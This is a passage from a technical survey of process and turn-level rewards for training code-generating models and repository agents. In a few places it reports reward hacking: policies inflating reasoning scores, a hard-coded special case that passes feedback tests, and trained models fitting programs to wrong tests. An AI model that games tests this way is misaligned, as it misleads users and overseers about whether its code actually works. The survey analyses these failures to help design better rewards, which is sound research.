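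The same result raises a doubt about what CodePRM has learned. Unlike its rivals, it receives each program's results on the public half of the tests. When only one program comes from a step, the step's label is that program's score on the private tests, which CodePRM can largely predict from the public results without evaluating the plan. A baseline that keeps the program passing the most public tests would have shown how much of the result this explains, but Li and colleagues do not report one. When they gave the feedback to GPT-4o-mini and the untrained Qwen model, both became better scorers but stayed behind CodePRM, so the training added something beyond access to the results.

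### Generate, verify, refine

Because CodePRM gives every step its own score, it can also indicate which part of a plan to rewrite. Li and colleagues built a repair loop around this:

1. **Generate.** A model explores a tree of plans, with three options for each next step, and writes a program at each node.
2. **Verify.** If a program fails a public test, CodePRM scores the steps of its plan and flags those at or below a threshold, such as 0.5.
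3. **Refine.** The model reads the plan, the code and the error messages, rewrites the flagged steps in a sentence or two each, and writes new code.

The search stops after at most 16 programs. RethinkMCTS, an earlier method, also searches over plans and rewrites them, but it always rewrites the most recent step.

| Model and method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 35 | 29 | 16 |
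| GPT-4o-mini, RethinkMCTS | 59 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CodePRM | 62 | 57 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, one attempt | 27 | 23 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, RethinkMCTS | 50 | 41 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, CodePRM | 53 | 46 | 17 |

Search and repair account for most of the improvement over a single attempt. CodePRM adds one to eight solved problems in each column. It also beat RethinkMCTS in all six comparisons on problems from the contest site Codeforces, and its average lead across both collections was about four points. Some of this advantage may come from the search itself, which also used CodePRM's scores to choose which branches to explore.

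As Li and colleagues raised the threshold, the model rewrote more of the plan, but performance did not keep rising, probably because the model was then rewriting steps that were already right.

### Can it judge an unfinished attempt?

Zhang and colleagues, who developed FunPRM, argue that CodePRM is not really a process reward model because it needs feedback from an executable program and so cannot score partial solutions directly.

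A model can write a complete program from a half-written plan at any point, so the objection applies to half-written code but not to half-written plans. In the tree search, every node has its own program, so even a plan with one step has test results. Each step therefore requires writing a program and running the tests. The score also depends on one implementation, which may have a bug that the plan did not cause.

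The objection matters less in Best-of-N and repair, where the programs already exist and the scorer only has to compare them or locate the weak step. CodePRM can't save the computation of writing code from a bad plan. A scorer that reads only the plan could in principle, but the one Li and colleagues trained was useless. Zhang and colleagues left CodePRM out of their experiments because it needs more computation and public tests, which some benchmarks lack, so there is no direct comparison with FunPRM.

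### Criticism in place of a trained scorer

If the execution results carry most of the information, a trained scorer may be unnecessary. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, take this position. In their method, ORPS (Outcome-Refining Process Supervision), one model writes the programs and criticises them. A step is one round of reasoning, coding and testing:

1. From each attempt it has kept, the model writes 20 new versions, each with some reasoning and a complete program.
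2. The system runs the programs and computes an outcome score from their correctness, speed and complexity.
3. The model reads its reasoning alongside these results, writes a criticism, and gives the attempt a process score.
4. The system averages the two scores and keeps the three best attempts for the next round, for up to five rounds.

Repair methods usually patch one program, whereas ORPS keeps several attempts in progress, so a model can abandon a brute-force solution for a different algorithm. This takes a lot of compute. By Yu and colleagues' formula, the default settings require up to 640 model calls per problem.

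The ORPS paper reports an average improvement of 26.9 percent across five models and three benchmarks. This figure matches the percentage-point gain over a single program written after step-by-step reasoning, when ORPS can run the benchmark's own tests during its search. The next table gives averages over the five models, both for this setting and for the more realistic one in which the model writes its own tests. LBPP is a set of 162 harder problems.

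| Comparison | LBPP | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPS with the benchmark's tests, against one program | +35.2 | +25.3 | +20.1 | +26.9 |
| ORPS with tests it wrote itself, against one program | +16.9 | +8.3 | +1.9 | +9.0 |
| ORPS with tests it wrote itself, against Best-of-N | +3.3 | −0.1 | −2.9 | +0.1 |

When the model wrote the tests, ORPS did no better on average than generating many programs and keeping the one that did best on such tests (Best-of-N). It did better on the harder problems and worse on the easiest. Yu and colleagues do not report Best-of-N with the benchmark's tests, so it is unknown how much of the 26.9 points comes from the criticism. Selection with a benchmark's tests alone can be powerful, as Chen and colleagues found on HumanEval.

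One of the paper's examples shows how the criticism can go wrong. The task is to split a list of numbers into as few groups as possible, where the numbers in each group share a divisor greater than 1. The program compares each new number only with the last member of a group. The criticism notes that three tests fail, but wrongly states that this check guarantees a common divisor, and recommends sorting the list. The revised program sorts the list and keeps the faulty check. For [6,10,15] it still returns 1, because 6 and 10 share the divisor 2, and 10 and 15 share the divisor 5. The right answer is 2, because no number greater than 1 divides all three.

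### Does the scorer need training?

To test whether a trained scorer could do better, Yu and colleagues trained two PRMs on individual lines of reasoning. One learned from 13,644 labels by GPT-4o. The other learned from 836 steps that three of the researchers spent 12 hours each checking. They then replaced the model's criticism with each PRM in turn and limited the number of model calls. The table gives pass@1 in percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

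| Scorer | LBPP, 20 calls | LBPP, 50 calls | LBPP, 100 calls | CodeContests, 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, GPT-4o labels | 44.4 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 4.9 |
| PRM, human-checked labels | 40.7 | 38.3 | 42.0 | 9.9 |
| ORPS | 48.4 | 55.6 | 64.2 | 20.6 |

More computation helped ORPS but not the trained scorers. With the GPT-4o labels, a larger search made the results worse, perhaps because the scorer had more chances to rank a bad attempt above a better one.

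Yu and colleagues conclude that training a PRM is unnecessary, but their other results suggest more narrowly that the models scoring individual lines failed mainly because they judged reasoning without seeing what the code did. On LBPP, an untrained line scorer reached 38.3 percent and a trained one 32.1, while ORPS reached 59.9 with execution results and 43.8 without them. The failure of the mathematics-style PRM in the CodePRM experiments agrees with this explanation.

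Once a scorer has that evidence, training may still help on hard problems. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in their repair loop, without training it for the task. With the better of two rules for choosing which steps to rewrite, the programs passed an average of 75.5, 77.6 and 43.5 percent of the tests at the three APPS levels. With CodePRM as the verifier, they passed 77.2, 76.3 and 48.2 percent.

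Agreement between the human annotators was only 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experienced programmers often disagree about whether a reasoning step is good, a scorer trained on their labels has an unclear target. Labels based on running code avoid this disagreement, but they measure the programs instead of the reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning only when the code passes

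CodePRM and ORPS guide a search and leave the policy unchanged. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the quality of reasoning as a training reward. Masud and colleagues describe this method under its earlier name, Posterior-GRPO. Its scorer rates the reasoning as a whole and does not take the code as input.

To train it, a 32-billion-parameter model writes a piece of reasoning for each problem, an improved version, and a version with a deliberate flaw such as a false statement or a missing step. The scorer learns to rank the better of two versions higher by minimizing

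loss = −log σ(score of better version − score of worse version)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. During training with GRPO, each attempt then gets

reward = format + test result + test result × reasoning score

The format term is 1 if the answer has the required layout, the test result is 1 only if every test passes, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A well-formatted attempt gets exactly 1 if it fails any test, regardless of its reasoning score, and between 2 and 3 if it passes them all.

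This condition limits gaming because a failing attempt gets no reward for impressive reasoning. If the reasoning score were added instead, a failing attempt with perfect marks for reasoning would get 2, as much as a passing attempt with the worst marks. When Fan and colleagues tried this, the reasoning score rose almost to 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, which gives failed programs partial credit, also worked less well than the strict condition.

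The policy can still game the reasoning reward. When every attempt in a group passes, only the reasoning scores differ, and GRPO magnifies even tiny differences, as it can with Pylint scores. The policy can then gain by writing reasoning that scores higher, even if the reasoning is no better. A wrong program that passes the tests also earns the reasoning reward. When every attempt fails, the reasoning reward is still 0.

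ReCode still improved the model's scores. Over nine benchmark scores, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4 percent before training, 54.9 after GRPO with test results alone, and 58.5 with ReCode. On LiveCodeBench, ReCode scored 68.3 percent on easy problems, compared with 58.5 for GRPO, and 20.8 on medium ones, compared with 15.1. Both scored 9.7 on hard problems. The percentages imply that ReCode solved about four more easy problems and three more medium ones. The trained model also wrote 23 percent fewer tokens, so longer reasoning does not explain the improvement.

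The improvement is surprising given how weak the scorer is. On 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning, it picked the better one 62.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4-Turbo reached only 63.7 percent. The link between reasoning and results is not strong either. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the reasoning behind 44,000 programs, then set aside about a quarter because the code did not match the reasoning. Among the rest, 27 percent of programs with flawless reasoning passed, compared with 23 percent of those with flawed reasoning. This difference is small, though certainly real given the number of programs.

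Because ReCode gives all the reasoning one score, it doesn't show whether scoring individual steps would help further. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests this more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter model with the same written criteria and judge, applied either to the whole attempt or to each step. Scoring each step gave better results on all four code benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

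## Rewarding each attempt in multi-turn repair

In multi-turn repair, the model submits a program, sees an error message or a failed test, and tries again until a program passes the visible tests or the turns run out. Running the tests gives each program a score, so the difficulty is deciding how much credit each turn should get based on the series of scores.

### Four ways to reward a repair

Suppose the tests are again [1,1,2], [3,3,3] and [1,2,3]. In turn 1 the model submits longest_run, which fails only [1,2,3]. In turn 2, after seeing the failed test and its expected result, the model changes line 2 to `best = 1` and passes all three. The last two columns of the table give the totals for two other models, one that fails every test before finding the same repair and one that passes every test on its first attempt.

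| Reward | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Total | Total, failing everything first | Total, right at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of tests passed, every turn | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Improvement, counted from zero | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Improvement after turn 1 only | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

Two of these rewards create bad incentives. Adding up the shares gives a higher reward for a nearly correct program followed by a correct one than for a correct program on the first turn, so a model can gain by delaying. Rewarding only the improvement after turn 1 is worse, because the model that starts by failing everything gets three times as much as the one that starts with longest_run, and the model that needs no repair gets nothing.

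### When improvement rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that explains the difference. Assign a number, called a potential, to every situation the model can be in. Then add a reward equal to the rise in potential at each step, or a penalty equal to the fall. The theorem states that these additions never change which policies are best. Without discounting, the additions for a step from situation s to situation s′ are

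extra reward = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the potential. Over a whole dialogue the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the difference between the end and the start. The start is the bare problem statement, which is the same for every attempt, and the end must have a fixed potential, normally 0.

Improvement counted from zero fits this rule if the potential is the share of tests that the latest program passes and the original reward is the final share. Turn 1 raises the potential from 0 to 2/3 and earns 2/3. Turn 2 earns the final score of 1, but the potential drops from 2/3 to 0 as the dialogue ends, which leaves 1/3. If the original reward is binary, the same drop makes a dialogue stuck at 2/3 lose what it earned in turn 1. Without the drop, a failed dialogue keeps its partial credit, and the reward again has the weaknesses of pass-share rewards.

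A final reward needs no shaping, so it trivially satisfies the theorem. The other two schemes in the table do not. Rewarding improvement only after turn 1 means measuring it from the first program's score, which the model controls.

The theorem applies to the sum of rewards over a dialogue, so it does not cover a method that credits each turn with its own improvement and ignores what happens later. Training code often mixes the two ideas. *TRACE* (2026), for example, trains agents on long tasks using changes in the estimated value of each state as extra credit, alongside the usual GRPO advantage for the final result.

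### One reward at the end

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the simplest scheme. The model had up to three attempts at each problem and received feedback from the public tests. The reward for the dialogue was +1 if the last program passed both the public tests and a separate private set, and −1 otherwise. A response without valid code received a penalty of 0.2.

A single final reward can still give each turn a different advantage. Gehring and colleagues trained with PPO and a value function that predicts the result before each response. Suppose it predicts −0.2 before turn 1 and 0.4 before turn 2, when the model has seen the failed test. If the repair succeeds, the advantages before normalization are 1.2 for the faulty longest_run and 0.6 for its correction. The faulty program led to success, so the update reinforces it, and does so more strongly than it reinforces the repair.

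The experiments used about 12,700 training problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems, and Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To separate the effect of repair from that of extra attempts, the researchers compared one dialogue of up to three programs with three independent programs, from which one was selected. The table gives the percentage of 165 test problems solved.

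| Model | Three independent programs | One dialogue of up to three |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| 8B, RLEF | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, before training | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| 70B, RLEF | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, the feedback barely helped, and the models often resubmitted the same program. This agrees with earlier work, cited by Gehring and colleagues, that found independent sampling beat LDB when both had the same number of samples. After training, the dialogue was clearly better. The size of the 70B model's gain is slightly uncertain because the paper's text gives its final score as 38.0.

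Three further controls help show where the gain came from:

- **Feedback from another problem.** When the trained models received error messages for an unrelated program, they repaired far fewer mistakes. The chance that at least one of ten dialogues succeeded fell only slightly, however, so the models could still find some solutions by trying different programs.
- **No feedback during training.** The 8B model then solved 10.9 percent instead of 16.0. This run also required three programs every time, even if an earlier one had passed, so it differs in more than the feedback.
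- **Training on single attempts.** The 70B model then solved 32.9 percent in dialogues. About 5 of its 13 points of improvement therefore came without any practice at repair.

These results and the equal budgets are good evidence that the models learned to use feedback, although part of the gain came from writing better programs in general.

### Treating every turn as a fresh start

Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, argue that repair does not need credit across turns at all. Their method, µCode, assumes that a correct program can be written from any point in the dialogue in one step. Whether a program is correct depends on the problem and not on the attempts before it, so a bad attempt never closes off a solution. In their notation, the optimal policy's advantage for a program y is

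A*(s, y) = R(x, y) − max R(x, y′)

where s is the dialogue so far, x is the problem, R is 1 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all possible programs y′. The dialogue s does not appear on the right-hand side.

This is true of an ideal policy, which would not need feedback. But a real model may not find the problem with longest_run until it gets the test result for [1,2,3]. Its first attempt was then useful even though it was wrong, and µCode gives the attempt no credit for that.

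µCode trains by imitation. The model first produces repair dialogues, and a second model, the verifier, learns from test results to rank the programs. For each problem, µCode takes the program that the verifier ranks highest and makes it the target answer at every turn of every dialogue. If that program begins with `best = 1`, the model learns to write it both as a first attempt and as a response to the failed test.

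Jain and colleagues trained on only 374 MBPP problems and allowed the model three turns per problem. Their main baseline, Multi-STaR, trains the model to imitate whole dialogues that ended in a correct program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the model writes one program per turn.

| Training | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
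| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| µCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |

µCode beat Multi-STaR in three columns, but it did worse than the untrained model in two. The scores rise when the system writes five programs per turn and picks one, although the public tests do much of that work. For the 8B model on MBPP, µCode solved 60.5 percent with a random choice, 68.7 percent with a choice based on public tests, and 68.8 percent when the verifier broke ties.

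Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, make the same assumption in reinforcement learning. They collect dialogues once, cut them off at different turns, and train the model to write only the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests that this program passes. Every program in a GRPO group continues the same dialogue, so rewarding improvement instead would subtract the same earlier score from every program's reward and leave the advantages unchanged.

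On 175 LiveCodeBench problems with eight turns, COBALT raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 32.3 to 38.5 percent and that of a distilled Llama model of the same size from 22.7 to 31.7 percent. Training on single attempts raised the scores to 34.7 and 27.7 percent, so again some of the improvement did not depend on repair.

COBALT also provides a check on the one-step assumption. Chen and colleagues kept only dialogues that contained at least one correct program, because otherwise there was little evidence that the model could recover. They grouped 250 other problems by how often the model that collected the dialogues had reached a correct program. Where it had done so in 25 to 50 percent of dialogues, training raised the share solved from 30.1 to 57.4 percent. On the hardest problems, where it had done so in fewer than 25 percent, training still helped, but raised the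 share only from 2.1 to 7.9 percent.

### Credit for a useful failure

*MURPHY* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a failed program deserves credit if its feedback leads to a good repair. It extends GRPO to a tree of attempts. The model writes eight programs, and each one that fails gets its own feedback and eight repairs, for up to 72 programs per problem over two turns. MURPHY then passes rewards back from the repairs to the failed program in one of two ways:

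maximum rule: adjusted reward = the larger of the program's own score and its best repair's score

mean rule: adjusted reward = (own score + γ × mean score of its repairs) / 2

Here γ is the weight given to later results, and the mean rule is written for two turns. Suppose one of eight repairs of longest_run passes every test and the other seven still pass two of three. The maximum rule gives longest_run a reward of 1, while the mean rule with γ = 1 gives it 0.69.

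The maximum rule works like a hard completion label for a whole attempt and is just as sensitive to luck. It also rewards an attempt that passes immediately no more than one that passes after repair. If one of the eight first attempts passes and each of the others has at least one successful repair, all eight get a reward of 1, so the first turn produces no update.

Even so, the maximum rule worked better in the experiments, which used 1,000 training problems and models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Given up to three attempts, OLMo-2-7B solved 52.2 percent of HumanEval when trained with the maximum rule and 41.9 percent with the mean rule. Most of that gap was already present on the first attempt, where the scores were 45.5 and 37.4 percent. Repair added 6.7 points under the maximum rule and 4.5 under the mean rule, so better use of feedback accounted for only about a fifth of the difference.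 With Qwen3-1.7B, the two rules differed by about one point after three attempts.

The most informative baseline is GRPO-MT, which gives every program in a dialogue the final program's reward. *MURPHY* compares it with a version of its own method that discards some of the programs before the update. With Qwen3-1.7B on HumanEval, this version beat GRPO-MT by 3.1, 5.6 and 2.7 points under three repair procedures, or by about four to nine problems. Across the main HumanEval and MBPP experiments, the largest lead over the best competing method was 6.2 points. On LiveCodeBench, the lead with five attempts was about 4 points on both medium and hard problems.

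### Comparing credit rules directly

The methods so far differ in models, data and numbers of attempts. Liao, Chen and Tang (2026), in *TCPO*, compared several reward rules in the same training set-up, with eight dialogues of five turns per problem. Their own rule starts with the improvement over the best earlier score, which is initially zero. It adds a reward for keeping a solved program solved and a penalty for breaking it. Each training dialogue runs for all five turns even after a success, so that the model can break a working program.

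A failed turn that brings no improvement can still earn credit in two ways. The first, hindsight, compares the best score later in the same dialogue with the average for similar failed turns in other dialogues. The second has the model write eight alternatives from the same point and compares the original program's score with theirs. The second method takes more computation, so it covers at most ten turns per problem, chosen because the model gave their text a low probability.

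The table gives LiveCodeBench results for a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if any program in any of eight dialogues is correct.

| Credit for a turn | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Final result, same for all turns | 27.9 |
| The turn's own score | 30.3 |
| Change from the previous score | 30.4 |
| Change from the best earlier score, with rewards for keeping and penalties for breaking | 31.5 |
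| The same, with hindsight | 31.7 |
| Full method | 32.2 |

More than half of the 4.3-point gain comes from giving each turn its own score, of any kind, instead of the shared final result. Using the score itself or the change in score worked equally well, and the more elaborate comparisons added about two points. Every reward rule had the same limit of 40 programs per problem, so extra attempts do not explain the differences. But the table has no error bars. Success rates would also be lower for a user who cannot recognise the correct program among the 40.

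TCPO's formulas also have a version of the bad-start problem. Liao and colleagues normalize credit across all dialogues at the same turn, even if they started from different programs. Suppose half of the dialogues go from 2/3 to 1 in turn 2, as longest_run does, and the other half go from 0 to 1. The improvements are 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3, so the normalized credit for repairing longest_run is −1. Training then discourages a correct repair because the starting program had less to fix. The credit for turn 1 does favour the better start, and TCPO gives earlier turns more weight. But comparing only repairs of the same program, as MURPHY and COBALT do, avoids the problem.

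Scoring each turn does not always help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trained Qwen3-8B over four turns with several combinations of rewards. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Final result, ordinary GRPO | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Final result, reduced for later successes | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Share of tests passed each turn | 29.6 | 29.4 |
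| Share each turn and reduced final result | 32.0 | 35.8 |
| Reweighted tests each turn | 31.1 | 37.6 |
| Reweighted tests and reduced final result | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did worse than rewarding the final result alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of easy tests. For 53 percent of the problems they examined, more than 90 percent of the tests were each passed by at least 80 percent of the model's programs. A program can then score well without handling any difficult case. Their method reduces the weight of tests with similar pass rates, then gives extra weight to tests that few programs pass. If nearly every program passes [1,1,2] and [3,3,3] but few pass [1,2,3], the first correction alone lowers longest_run's share of the possible reward from 2/3 to 1/2.

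### When the feedback gives away the reward

After seeing that [1,2,3] should give 1, a model could insert this line at the top of longest_run:

```
    if xs == [1, 2, 3]: return 1
```

The program now passes all three tests and earns the same reward as a real repair under every scheme in the first table, but it still returns 0 for [4,5,6]. Training can therefore teach the model to copy expected outputs when the tests shown as feedback also determine the reward.

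Gehring and colleagues kept some tests private for this reason, and COBALT likewise shows a failing public test but bases the reward on hidden ones. MURPHY uses the same tests for both feedback and reward during training. Its benchmark scores come from hidden tests, so copied outputs cannot explain its gains, though copying may have wasted some of the training. Liao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not describe separate tests for feedback and reward. If their feedback includes expected outputs, some of the repairs in their results could be copies.

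Keeping the feedback tests separate from the scoring tests gives the model less feedback. The CodeContests test problems typically have one public test. When Gehring and colleagues gave their trained 70B model feedback on failures from up to 20 tests, including private ones, its score rose from 38.0 to 41.2 percent. The 8B model's score fell from 16.0 to 14.4 percent. Some of the 70B model's gain may come from copying, since the feedback included tests that also determined its score.

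Hidden tests also do not stop a model from trusting feedback too much. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems. In the running example, the feedback might list 2 as the expected output for [1,2,3], and a model with a correct program would have to ignore it. Over eight turns, the COBALT-trained Qwen model's score fell from 47.0 to 41.4 percent, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got worse.

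Training made this behaviour more common. Using GPT-5 as a judge, the researchers counted 229 cases in which the original Qwen model had made its program fit a wrong test by hard-coding an answer or changing what the program was meant to do, and 855 after training. Adding dialogues with wrong feedback to the training data cut the number to 85, and the model then improved over the eight turns, reaching 50.5 percent. However, it did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, apparently because it had become less likely to act on correct feedback.

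## Reproduction tests and intermediate checks for agents working in repositories

In the repair dialogues above, the tests existed before the model started. An agent that fixes a bug in a large code base usually gets only a written report, so it has to find the faulty code and write its own test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of such tasks, contains 500 issues from open-source Python projects. It grades each patch with tests the agent never sees. Some fail on the original code and should pass after the fix, and the rest check that existing features still work.

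A run usually has these stages:

1. Search the repository for names and error messages from the report.
2. Read the code that the search finds.
3. Write a reproduction test, which fails because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed.
4. Edit the code.
5. Run the reproduction test again, along with the project's existing tests.
6. Submit the patch.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, a model with 30 billion parameters took about 83 steps per issue, so a single pass-or-fail result gives little information about any one of them. Several points along the way can be checked separately:

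| Milestone | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found the code | The agent opened a file that the developers' fix changes | The agent may misunderstand the code |
| Reproduced the bug | The new test fails on the original code | It may fail for another reason, such as a bad import |
| Changed the behaviour | The same test passes with the patch and fails without it | The test may expect the wrong result |
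| Kept the rest working | The existing tests still pass | They may not cover the changed code |
| Fixed the bug | The hidden tests pass | They may be incomplete |

The agent can run the middle three checks itself. The first needs the developers' fix and the last needs the hidden tests, so those two checks can only be run in training or evaluation.

### One bug from report to patch

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a bug in moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user created a security group (a set of firewall rules) and requested only that group's rules. Moto returned two rules instead of one because it ignored the filter and included the default group.

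The request stores the filter under numbered keys such as `Filter.1.Name`. Line 197 of the code that handles the request looks for a key called exactly `Filter`, finds nothing, and passes on an empty value. The next layer of code, the backend, treats this as a request for every group. The developers fixed the bug by changing one line:

```
- filters = self._get_param("Filter")
+ filters = self._filters_from_querystring()
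```

In the first run, the model had reproduced the bug and read line 197 by step 22. It then spent about 100 steps in the backend adding group IDs to the rules and the output, and broke an existing test. In a second version of the run, the researchers' system replaced step 25 with a search for how a neighbouring function reads its filters. That function uses the correct helper, and the model then made the one-line fix.

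| Check | Backend run | Redirected run |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the right file | Yes | Yes |
| Reproduced the bug | Yes | Yes |
| Existing tests still pass | No | Yes |

The first two checks would reward both runs equally, because the runs were identical until after those milestones. The existing tests catch the bad patch but would not have revealed the original bug. The project's test for this function searches the returned rules for a matching ID but doesn't count them, so it passes even when the function returns too many.

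### Using the known fix to supervise steps

The redirected step came from a method that uses the developers' fix to decide which steps make progress. One language model reads the fix and lists the facts and milestones someone would need before writing it. A second model removes anything that gives away the answer. For the moto bug, it rejected "the fix is to call `_filters_from_querystring()`" but kept the fact that a neighbouring function uses this helper. The result is a graph showing which facts depend on which others.

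Each step of a run then gets a score:

progress = facts newly established / facts available to establish

A fact is available once the run has established everything it depends on. A step that establishes a fact before then scores 0. After step 22 of the moto run, four facts were available. Checking the neighbouring function established one of them and scored 1/4. Reading the helper's definition then scored 1/5, and finding the same pattern in other files scored 1/4. The three scores add up to 0.70, compared with 0.25 for the continuation these steps replaced.

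The system builds each run in overlapping windows of ten steps. A teacher model that cannot see the fix writes several continuations, and the system may rewrite one step in each to seek an available fact. It keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress. If the final patch passes the tests, the run becomes an example for a smaller model to imitate. The system therefore uses the step scores to select training data, not as rewards in reinforcement learning.

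The table gives results for a student model with 32 billion parameters.

| Runs used for training | SWE-bench Verified solved (%) | Cost per issue ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's runs that passed the tests | 39.6 | 0.92 |
| The same, from four attempts per issue | 43.2 | 0.86 |
| Redirected runs, same number as in the first row | 42.4 | 0.85 |
| All redirected runs | 50.4 | 0.78 |

With equal numbers of runs, redirected runs added 2.8 points, or 14 issues. The advantage ranged from 0.6 to 2.8 points across the eight combinations of two students, two teachers and two benchmarks. It was small, but chance is unlikely to explain a positive result in all eight.

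Using all the redirected runs added another 8 points. Many of these runs came from issues the teacher could not solve alone, and ordinary filtering had left about 70 percent of issues without training data. The known fix therefore seems to help mainly by making hard issues usable, and less by improving steps. Most of this benefit was lost when the researchers stopped checking that rewritten steps relied only on information already found during the run, and the student's score fell from 50.4 to 43.2 percent.

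### When the test shares the patch's mistake

Without a known fix, the main evidence is the agent's own reproduction test, which can be wrong in the same way as its patch. Suppose a user reports that `longest_run([1,2,3])` returns 0. An agent changes line 2 to `best = 1` and writes this test:

```
def test_longest_run():
    assert longest_run([1, 2, 3]) == 1
    assert longest_run([]) == 1
```

The test fails on the original function and passes with the patch, so it meets the definition of a reproduction test. But its second assertion repeats the patch's mistake, since the answer for an empty list should be 0. A correct patch would also change line 10 to `return best if xs else 0`, and it would fail this test. A reward based on the test would therefore be higher for the wrong patch.

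A test can also be too lenient. For the moto bug, a test that only counts the returned rules would accept a patch that always returns the first rule, whichever group it belongs to.

These errors are common with an untrained agent. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* measured how well agents' tests distinguished correct from incorrect patches in a fixed collection. Before training, the tests accepted 30 percent of the incorrect patches and failed to accept 32 percent of the correct ones.

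### Choosing patches with generated tests

Even imperfect reproduction tests can help choose among several patches. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write these tests from the issue description. The training examples came from a larger model that was given each project's real test and generated an explanation of how to construct it. The generated test scripts print one message if they trigger the bug and another if they finish without an error.

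For each issue, the system samples 100 tests and keeps five valid ones. It discards patches that break existing tests, ranks the rest by how many of the five they pass, and has a trained reward model choose between the top two. With 50 candidate patches per issue, this solved 41.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 35.8 percent for a single patch. Zeng and colleagues do not report how much of this gain came from the reproduction tests. Because the same model wrote all five tests, they may reflect the same misreading of the issue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independently written tests.

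*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* shows more directly why it matters to run a test both with and without the patch. Its search method tries up to eight combinations of location and repair approach, scoring each patch as follows:

- **1.2** if the reproduction test passes with the patch and fails without it, the existing tests pass, and the reproduction test runs the changed lines.
- **1.0** if the reproduction test gives the same results but one of the other two checks is missing.
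- **0.3** if the test passes with the patch but the run without it gives no clear result.
- **0** if the test passes both with and without the patch, or gives no usable result.

A score of at least 1.0 can end the search. The method solved 264 of the 500 issues, compared with 234 for eight ordinary attempts, and took about half as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, it solved only 237. Removing the checks on existing tests and changed lines made little difference (261 solved).

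Asking the agent to review its own patch did not help. The agent solved 184 issues with up to three rounds of review, compared with 189 in a single attempt without review. About four in five review rounds changed no code.

### Rewarding good working habits

Agents cannot learn from patch tests alone if they never produce a working patch. Partial credit for passing some of the hidden tests may not help either. Li and Shi (2026) found in *RLVP* that two thirds of 48 SWE-bench issues with single-file fixes had only one test that the fix should make pass, so the share of tests passed is the same as a binary result. On the remaining issues, which had more than one such test, a 30-billion-parameter model passed none of them in 156 attempts.

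Li and Shi therefore tried rewarding the way the agent worked. An 8-billion-parameter agent tried to fix bugs in SWE-smith, a collection of repositories with artificial faults. It earned credit for running tests and making edits that the system could verify, and lost credit for repeating a failed command or editing without testing. They rewarded a comparison agent only for passing the hidden test, and trained each version twice.

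| Measure, per attempt | Hidden test only | With rewards for habits |
|---|---|---|
| Productive actions, first run | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Productive actions, second run | 1.5 | 11.4 |
| Bugs fixed | about 0 | about 0 |

In the two runs, the agent rewarded for its habits also came to run tests 7.6 and 12.9 times per attempt, and it almost stopped repeating errors or leaving edits untested. The other agent's behaviour stayed about the same, as expected when every attempt in a group gets the same reward.

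This experiment shows that process rewards can change an agent's behaviour when outcome rewards cannot, but not that the new behaviour helps to fix bugs. Li and Shi acknowledge that the increase in test runs is partly a direct result of rewarding them. They consider the drop in repeated errors and untested edits less circular evidence, but the reward penalized exactly those actions. They suggest that the 8B model was too weak to fix these bugs and that better habits might help a stronger model, but they did not test this.

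Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, provides a way to write such rewards as rules over sequences of actions. One example uses the following points:

| Pattern | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two searches or file reads before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Any edit | +0.15 |
| A test run within five steps of an edit | +0.25 |
| Submission | +0.10 |
| A test run before the first edit | +0.10 |
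| Five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| First edit without any earlier search or reading | −0.05 |

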